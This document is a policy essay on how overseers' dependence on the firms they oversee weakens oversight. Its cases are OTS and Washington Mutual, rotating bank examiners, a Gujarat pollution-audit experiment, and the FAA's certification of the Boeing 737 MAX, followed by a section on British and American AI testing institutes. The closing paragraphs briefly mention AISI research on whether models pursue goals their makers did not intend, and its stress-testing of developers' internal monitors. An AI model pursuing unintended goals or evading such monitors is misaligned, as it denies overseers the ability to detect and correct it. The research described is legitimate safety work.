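OTS got another chance in October 2006, when the federal banking agencies told lenders to check whether borrowers could afford their mortgages once low introductory rates ran out. According to Washington Mutual's notes of a meeting that month, OTS officials called the guidance flexible and pointed out that it mostly used "should" rather than "must". The bank calculated that complying could cut sales of one of its riskiest loans by 33%. In March 2007 its chief enterprise risk officer advised waiting until regulators or bad publicity forced a change.

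The FDIC stood to pay if the bank failed, and in April 2007 it asked to check the loan files itself. OTS refused. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank posed a high risk before its examiners could go in, but it needed to go in to judge the risk. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this circular. Here the FDIC depended on another overseer for access, not on the bank.

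Supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5 on the CAMELS scale, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. OTS rated Washington Mutual a 2, meaning fundamentally sound, until February 2008, when it lowered the rating to 3. The FDIC pressed for a 4 that summer, but OTS resisted until 18 September. OTS closed the bank a week later. Washington Mutual had $307 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest in American banking history, according to the Senate report. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank in a sale that cost the insurance fund nothing.

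#### Were the fees to blame?

The Senate investigators mainly blamed a culture of deference to managers, vague standards, demoralised examiners and a habit of excusing risk while profits were good. They offered the fees only as a possible further cause. James Vanasek, formerly Washington Mutual's chief risk officer, speculated about whether OTS could have survived without the bank. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* says with much more confidence that OTS and the OCC held back for fear of losing banks and their fees. The centre is an advocacy group and was arguing for a new consumer agency.

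Several facts count against the idea that OTS was simply protecting its biggest payer. IndyMac, a thrift with about a tenth of Washington Mutual's assets, must have paid far less, yet OTS also gave it high ratings until shortly before it collapsed in July 2008, at a cost of $10.7 billion to the insurance fund. The FDIC had no charter fees to lose, but it did not challenge Washington Mutual's rating of 2 before 2008, because the bank was still making money. Two of the bank's former risk officers, who had also worked under the OCC, remembered the OCC as the tougher supervisor, although it was also funded by fees. Both men had an interest in spreading the blame, but that gave them no obvious reason to praise the OCC.

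Fees could still have mattered if OTS feared that a reputation for toughness would drive thrifts of all sizes to other charters. That would explain OTS's leniency toward IndyMac as well as Washington Mutual, but it is nearly impossible to test with a case study of one agency. The documents do show that the weakness lay in enforcement. Examiners found and recorded the problems, but their superiors did not make the bank fix them.

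Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave its work to the OCC, which had to absorb the agency by 21 July 2011, as HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling OTS* reported. Banks looking for an easier supervisor then had one fewer option, but they could still choose between state and national charters. The former OTS thrifts moved to another agency that depended on fees.

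### Two examiners for the same bank

Banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting offer better evidence than a single agency's record. The rotation grew out of a 1994 law meant to spare state-chartered banks two inspections in the same year. Each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size and not at all on how the bank is doing.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. State examiners then partly undid the federal downgrades by raising ratings more often.

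When federal examiners supervised them, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Some tidied their books ahead of a federal inspection. This would tend to shrink the measured gap in strictness between examiners, so the true gap may be larger.

Agarwal and colleagues rejected the more charitable explanation that state examiners do routine check-ups, like nurses, and leave the diagnosis to federal examiners. If that were so, state examiners would not keep reversing federal examiners' conclusions. The states were also most lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was doing badly and thorough inspections mattered most.

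There is also evidence that the stricter examiners were detecting real problems. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to have repaid the government's crisis aid. Individual banks with a wide gap were also more likely to get into severe trouble later. These are correlations, and a state with a weak economy could have both softer examiners and more failures, though that would less easily explain the bank-level result.

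The study offers less evidence on fees. Its summary of the causes of leniency emphasizes state examiners' concern for the local economy, with local unemployment as the strongest predictor. State departments that were short of money and trained staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door" through which officials leave for jobs at banks. Fees from banks are not among the main causes it lists, although fee dependence would produce the same pattern of ratings, because state departments charge the banks they supervise and can lose them to a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not rely on charter fees. The ratings alone therefore cannot show whether a state official was lenient to protect local jobs or to keep a bank's fees.

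The sample also leaves out the kind of bank that mattered most in the OTS case. Banks joined the rotation only if their last rating was 1 or 2, and those in the Federal Reserve System had to have less than $10 billion in assets. The results therefore describe small and medium-sized banks in fairly good health, none nearly as important to its supervisor's budget as Washington Mutual was to OTS's.

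Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela examined fees directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a 2014 working paper. Federal supervisors charge banks fees based on their size, at a rate that changes at set thresholds. Banks just above and just below a threshold are almost the same size, but another dollar of assets adds a different amount to their fees. If supervisors' treatment of banks also changes at the thresholds, fees are a more likely reason than size, which rises smoothly. Kisin and Manela concluded that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid more. Their method comes closer than the rotation study to isolating the effect of fees, but it works only if nothing else that affects supervision changes at the same thresholds. A single working paper is also weak evidence for a general rule.

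### Auditors hired by the polluter

A bank that leaves its supervisor has only a few others to choose from. A firm hiring an auditor may have dozens, and an auditor can win business by becoming known for leniency. Credit ratings offer limited evidence of this. Most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, but some charge investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

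Duflo and colleagues then ran an experiment on this problem with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, by an auditor the plant chose and paid. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, for about a day each time, measured what came out of its pipes and chimneys, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

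The scheme had reasonable safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. At these prices, auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

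#### The design

The study covered all 473 plants that were subject to the audits and run by small or medium-sized firms in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
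- **A central pool:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Backchecks:** staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

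Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen. The researchers then had two readings of the same pollution in both groups, one from the auditor and one from a college with no reason to favor the plant.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors' reports clustered suspiciously just within the legal limits. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but in the backchecks 59% were.

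Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backchecks met the standard, while the auditors reported a rate 29 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues sometimes describe this gap as 29% of audits falsely reporting compliance, but the figure is based on readings of single pollutants, and each audit contains several.

The new system cut this false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

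#### Why the same auditors matter

The new system might have attracted better auditors. The experiment makes it possible to check this because audit firms with spare time could also work for plants under the old rules. In the first year, 9 of the 42 firms worked in both groups, and in the second year, 15 of 34 did.

Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the old and new systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard under the new system. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the selection of honest firms cannot explain the result. The extra income cannot explain it either, since a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients, and neither can a general wish to behave well while researchers were watching. The firms were able to report high pollution and did so where the terms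 of the job rewarded accuracy.

A stricter version of the comparison measures each firm's reports against the backchecks. The result is similar but less certain, because fewer plants had both kinds of reading. The estimated effect is about a quarter smaller and could plausibly be due to chance.

Training, certification and codes of conduct, the usual remedies for biased auditing, try to improve the auditor, and Gujarat already had strict entry requirements. If the same audit firm files honest reports for one plant and false ones for another in the same season, changing the contract is more promising.

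#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre less. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre, and the average plant whose waste water got no further treatment discharged 191.

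The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.41. It also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. They argue that those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The way the regulator punished violations explains this well, since honest reports mainly worried the plants that were likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant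 exceeded it by less than 50%.

In a companion trial, Duflo and colleagues hired retired staff of the regulator to visit a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which roughly doubled inspections from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed a statistically insignificant fall in pollution of only about 0.1 standard deviations. The estimates from the two trials are too rough to prove that better audits work better than extra inspections, but they count against the idea that any additional scrutiny would have worked as well.

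#### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed. Every plant in the system got random assignment, pooled pay and backchecks together, and all of the system's auditors moved to accuracy pay at the same time. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The parts were also meant to support one another. Without random assignment, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, even if a pool paid the fee. An assigned auditor on a low fee might skip the measurements, and a well-paid one whose work nobody checked could still take a bribe. Removing the plant's control over payment may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

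There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the new system fell through the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as accuracy bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses mattered, but the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so the bonuses were not the only change. In the old system, auditors seemed to report more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise backcheck. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative, but if it is right, backchecks can make auditors more honest even when the client chooses and pays them.

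The study is the strongest evidence available that changing an overseer's incentives changes its findings, and the backchecks show that the new findings were closer to the truth. But the fee was only one of the incentives that changed, which limits what we can conclude from the study about funding dependence.

#### From experiment to policy

Duflo and colleagues recommended that the Gujarat regulator assign auditors centrally and at random each year, hire outside experts to check their work, and fix how they are paid. They thought the lesson also applied to India's environmental impact assessments, which developers commission for their own projects. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund rest on similar reasoning.

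A permanent scheme would need a lasting source of money. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money for the pool, so no plant paid for its own assigned auditor and the regulator did not have to collect a levy. The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

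Random assignment would also be harder to copy in fields where auditors need time to learn about a client. A new auditor can measure the smoke from a boiler on the first day, but may need months to understand the books of a multinational company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in such cases. Longer terms would give auditors and clients more time to grow friendly. The people who do the backchecks could also grow friendly with the plants, and two years was too short to find out whether plants would eventually learn to corrupt them.

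## Reliance on the manufacturer's data: the FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA depended on Boeing for data about the 737 MAX, not for money. Most of the FAA's money comes from federal taxes on airline tickets, air cargo and aviation fuel, and Congress adds the rest from general revenue. Boeing can lobby Congress about that budget but cannot withdraw it. Boeing also did not negotiate a fee with the FAA for certifying the MAX, and it could not take the aircraft to a rival American regulator. In March 2017 the FAA certified the MAX without understanding a piece of software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in the following two years killed 346 people.

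### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) states that a manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The manufacturer and the FAA divide the work into certification plans, which set out how the manufacturer will prove that each part of the design complies. The manufacturer also writes the safety assessments, which cover what could fail, how bad each failure would be and how likely it is.

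The FAA decides which certification plans its own staff will handle and delegates the rest to employees of the manufacturer under an Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme it created in 2005. Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees, who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep the new or safety-critical ones, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

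The FAA treated the MAX as an amended version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967, so it reviewed mainly what Boeing had changed. In late 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* takes these figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The Special Committee gives a different starting count, 35 of 93, and attributes the later transfers to the FAA's growing confidence in the design and in Boeing.

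The 2005 scheme also changed whom designees talked to. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new scheme, Boeing chose the designees, and its managers passed the designees' questions on to the FAA. The FAA wanted this buffer partly because its experts were getting too many inquiries.

The FAA then asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification of the aircraft's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the extra layers kept designees from raising concerns freely with the FAA, as the House committee notes.

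### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with only one of two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

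Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA early but only briefly. Its 482-slide technical briefing in May 2012 contained only two lines of text about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function could bring a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a designee agreed. Boeing has since disputed the House committee's reading of this meeting. Its lawyer told the committee that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS.

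Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid attention. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing also changed the software between first describing it and selling it. Engineers had designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at low speed too and gave it more power to move the tail surface. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

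Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. One of the managers, the MAX's chief project engineer, told investigators that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

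The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review. It later delegated that review to Boeing on the recommendation of an FAA engineer who did not know that the system had become more powerful.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, whose manual did not mention it, tried to keep the aircraft up. All 189 people on board died. The crew of the previous day's flight had encountered the same fault and survived by switching off power to the tail control, but the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. In March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

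### Where the information stopped

Boeing had information that would have shown MCAS was dangerous. Some of it never reached the FAA, some reached FAA staff who were not responsible for the safety assessment, and some reached the staff who were responsible, but in a form that hid its importance.

#### Information Boeing did not send

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds.

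Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the House committee that it had no record of sending them to the FAA and that no rule required it to. At least four designees knew of the finding, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

After the 2016 redesign, Boeing updated its hazard assessment and again concluded that a pilot reaction time over 10 seconds would be catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would react within four seconds and did not submit the assessment to the FAA. In another internal analysis, Boeing rated the failure of a sensor as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to matter. It did not submit that analysis either, because the FAA's list of required documents did not include it.

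Designees raised some of the right questions inside the company. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a designee asked what would happen if the system activated repeatedly and received false sensor readings. Colleagues decided that the behavior violated no requirement and made small adjustments. The designee did not take the concern to the FAA.

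Boeing continued to withhold information after certification. It had promised every buyer an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. By August 2017 it knew that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and a designee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. An acting head of the FAA later explained that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to deliver it in working order once it was part of the approved design.

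Pressure from managers may explain some of the designees' silence. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A settlement with the FAA that took effect earlier that year had barred the two most senior people in the designee unit from advocating for the company, but this evidently had not removed the pressure. The survey measured perceptions and did not show whether pressure had changed any findings. What happened with MCAS can also be explained without pressure, because designees had no duty to report most of what they knew and Boeing's managers stood between them and the FAA.

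The FAA could have demanded any of these documents, since Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the agency's certificate. It did not ask, because it thought MCAS was a minor change. According to the inspector general's 2021 report, the agency leaves it to the manufacturer to point out the important differences from earlier models (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA therefore needed Boeing's help to know where to use its powers. AI developers have a similar advantage over outside testers.

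#### Information that reached the wrong office

FAA test pilots flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 and knew that MCAS now operated at low speed. The FAA engineers responsible for the system's safety did not know, and neither did the official who had agreed to take it out of the manual.

Part of the FAA already knew about the redesign, so a rule forcing Boeing to disclose it would not have solved this problem. The inspector general blamed poor communication both within the FAA and between the FAA and Boeing.

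Delegation made the gap harder to close because, once Boeing's designees had taken over the MCAS documents, fewer FAA engineers had a reason to compare what they had read with what the test pilots had seen.

#### Information the FAA received but did not understand

According to Gates, Boeing also mentioned the redesign in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. The safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the international panel's finding that the documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". A reviewer would have had to work out the danger from separate documents.

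In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Several FAA engineers said they were seeing the system's full details for the first time. Some of the blame therefore belongs to Boeing's assessment rather than to the engineers' competence.

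A shortage of FAA staff made the problem worse. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design. By the panel's count, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

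The FAA was also slow to act when it had better information. The January analysis was still under management review when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

#### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee's Democratic staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture" in their report. Republican leaders on the same committee had taken a milder view earlier in 2020, when they responded to the inspector general's timeline. They said that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed a fresh look, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves Graves Statement*. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed in 2021 that both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that the process had led to "a significant misunderstanding"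 of MCAS.

The MCAS case is weak evidence that Boeing had captured the FAA, because an agency with no sympathy for Boeing would also have missed what was in analyses it had never seen.

The committee had better evidence in two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the Boeing 787, in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. The managers knew about the safety objections, so missing data cannot explain their decisions. Even so, the standard that Carpenter and Moss proposed would require showing that Boeing had steered the FAA away from the public interest, and had not simply won two technical arguments.

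### Could the FAA do the work alone?

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could never certify aircraft without the industry's help, and the agency's workload supports this argument. According to the Special Committee, from 2013 to 2017 the FAA's certification service issued 1,127 type certificate data sheets, which cover whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and 16,641 approvals for modifications, parts and equipment. The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also delegate. The manufacturer's engineers also know the product better than any official could.

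If, hypothetically, each of Boeing's 1,500 designees spent a fifth of their time on work for the FAA, replacing them might take about 300 full-time employees, more than six times the staff of the office that oversaw Boeing. The government would have to hire those people from a small pool of specialists, many of whom work for Boeing.

Defenders also cite the safety record, which is impressive but a poor measure of how well the FAA certifies aircraft. The Special Committee reports that deaths on air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. About a billion people fly in the United States each year, so the 2019 rate implies about six deaths. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, so the rate must leave out the 346 people they killed, who were flying on foreign airlines.

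Workload justifies delegation in general, but not the delegation of all 91 plans. The FAA could have left the familiar parts of the aircraft to Boeing and itself reviewed the few systems that could cause a crash, as it did at first with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation was desirable, but it recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical areas.

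In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, three unions representing FAA employees objected to the agency's plan to rely less on engineers' review of a design and more on audits after approval. They argued that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that late audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the MCAS case bears out their point about late audits.

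A later survey suggests that many of the FAA's safety staff shared the concern. In its certification service, 56% of respondents thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the invited staff responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

More staff would not have been enough without better information, because engineers would still have based their priorities on Boeing's description of the changes. The FAA continued to depend on Boeing after the crashes, despite closer scrutiny. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests, according to an investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff.

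### The 2020 Act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed most of the weaknesses that MCAS had exposed.

The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about new airliners to the FAA, including how any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the crew can fail. MCAS is such a system, so Boeing could no longer play down a system like it by calling it a minor change. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the rule faces civil penalties.

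Congress also barred the FAA from delegating the review of an airliner's critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption before delegating the review of MCAS to Boeing.

The Act also requires the FAA to approve each designee, though Boeing still selects them. It prohibits supervisors from interfering with designees' work and protects designees' right to talk directly to the FAA. That removes part of the buffer created in 2005, but Boeing still pays their salaries.

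The Act requires the FAA to form a team from different specialities for each new type of airliner, to help information reach the right people inside the agency. Congress could not as easily ensure that those people understand the information, because a manufacturer can disclose everything in thousands of pages and still leave an overworked engineer with no clear picture of the risk.

Section 103 of the Act required an expert panel to examine the safety culture of airliner manufacturers with delegated powers, which in practice meant Boeing.

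### What the Act achieved

The panel finished its review in February 2024 after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the management of its designees, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish a designee through salary decisions or by ranking them higher on the furlough list. Some of the designees interviewed doubted that Boeing's channels for reporting safety concerns would protect them.

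The FAA was slow to enforce the new protection. It issued guidance on interference in September 2022, almost two years after the Act, and added procedures a year later. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that the FAA had not required Boeing to provide enough detail about allegations of pressure, and that changes to the review process had delayed resolving them.

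The inspector general also found that FAA managers had begun a request to widen the powers of Boeing's designees without knowing that colleagues were investigating allegations of pressure on those designees.

The inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations made to the FAA in 2021 as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changes to old designs, under which the MAX qualified as an amended 737. The other is to require the FAA group that evaluates pilot training to document its approvals formally.

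#### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 MAX shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so the right to see every document in the factory would not have helped an inspector.

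The accident only partly tests the 2020 Act, which dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs. The plug's design was sound, and the fault arose when Boeing built the aircraft. But the accident does show the limits of another remedy, having the FAA, not Boeing, issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft. The FAA took back that power for all 737 MAX aircraft in November 2019, so it was responsible for the Alaska Airlines aircraft's certificate. It still did not discover that four bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall.

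#### More audits, same data

In the three years to September 2023, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, although its policy required only 54. The inspector general still concluded that these audits were a poor way of finding Boeing's production problems.

Final assembly involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787. If 300 audits had each covered a different process, the FAA would have reached about 4% of the total. Choosing well therefore mattered more than exceeding the minimum, but inspectors often picked areas they already knew. They mostly worked the first shift from Monday to Friday, and Boeing could reschedule tasks without telling them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, post resident inspectors at the plants they oversee.

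At its 787 assembly plant, Boeing kept records of which areas, workers and shifts had produced items that needed rework or replacement. These records would have helped FAA inspectors assess the risks there, but the inspectors did not ask for them, and no FAA rule required them to. In this case the FAA can hardly blame Boeing for withholding information. The FAA's own database also made it hard to see whether a violation was a repeat, the same weakness that had hampered the Office of Thrift Supervision in overseeing Washington Mutual.

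#### Returning powers to Boeing

In February 2022 the FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787. By October 2024 it still had no criteria for when to return either power to Boeing. Without criteria, outsiders could not tell whether a decision to return them reflected better manufacturing or pressure to deliver aircraft faster.

The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in mid-2025. That September it proposed $3.1 million in fines against the company for safety violations around the time of the door-plug accident. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a designee to approve a 737 MAX that the designee believed did not meet the standards. If this is true, the protections worked as they should, because the designee resisted and the FAA learned of it, but some Boeing staff were still applying pressure three years after Congress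 had prohibited it.

Later the same month, the FAA allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing's designees and FAA inspectors were to alternate weeks issuing the certificates.

This arrangement resembles the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, and it could provide similar evidence. If the two groups certify similar aircraft, the FAA could compare the number of faults each group catches and the number that airlines find after delivery. The comparison would require that Boeing be unable to move difficult aircraft into its own weeks, and that the FAA receive fault reports from the airlines as well as from Boeing.

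## Access by permission: government AI safety institutes

The FAA could have withheld its certificate until Boeing produced every document it asked for. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced AI models for the British government, cannot make a developer hand over anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only new legislation would change that. Its American counterpart also tests models under voluntary agreements. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so a developer they criticise cannot cut their budgets. But the developer can decline to send them its next model, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could also interrupt the supply of models.

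### Public money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says ministers set it up in 2023 because they thought governments had to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on threats such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

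The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By around the end of September 2026, the Trump administration had officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

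AISI has much more money than CAISI, its American counterpart. British ministers put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI's funding as precarious and its budget as roughly a tenth of AISI's. FAS, a think tank, was arguing for a larger and stronger centre, but the ratio between the two founding sums is similar.

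AISI has one financial tie to the industry through the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund it runs, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The money goes to researchers outside the institute, so losing it would not put AISI's testers out of work, though they still depend on AI companies for access to models.

### How a model reaches the testers

In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, a larger group of developers and governments agreed that governments should help test advanced models before release. These were political promises, so a company that broke one might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

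By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. In April it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly and share access to them. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the American institute, now called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

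The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. This is a sensible use of its staff, but it leaves the institute dependent on the few companies that build such models.

A developer may give AISI an unfinished version of a model. For one study of whether models pursue goals their makers did not intend, AISI used a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix problems, but the model may change again before release. Some developers also let AISI attack their defences. In 2026, its researchers stress-tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

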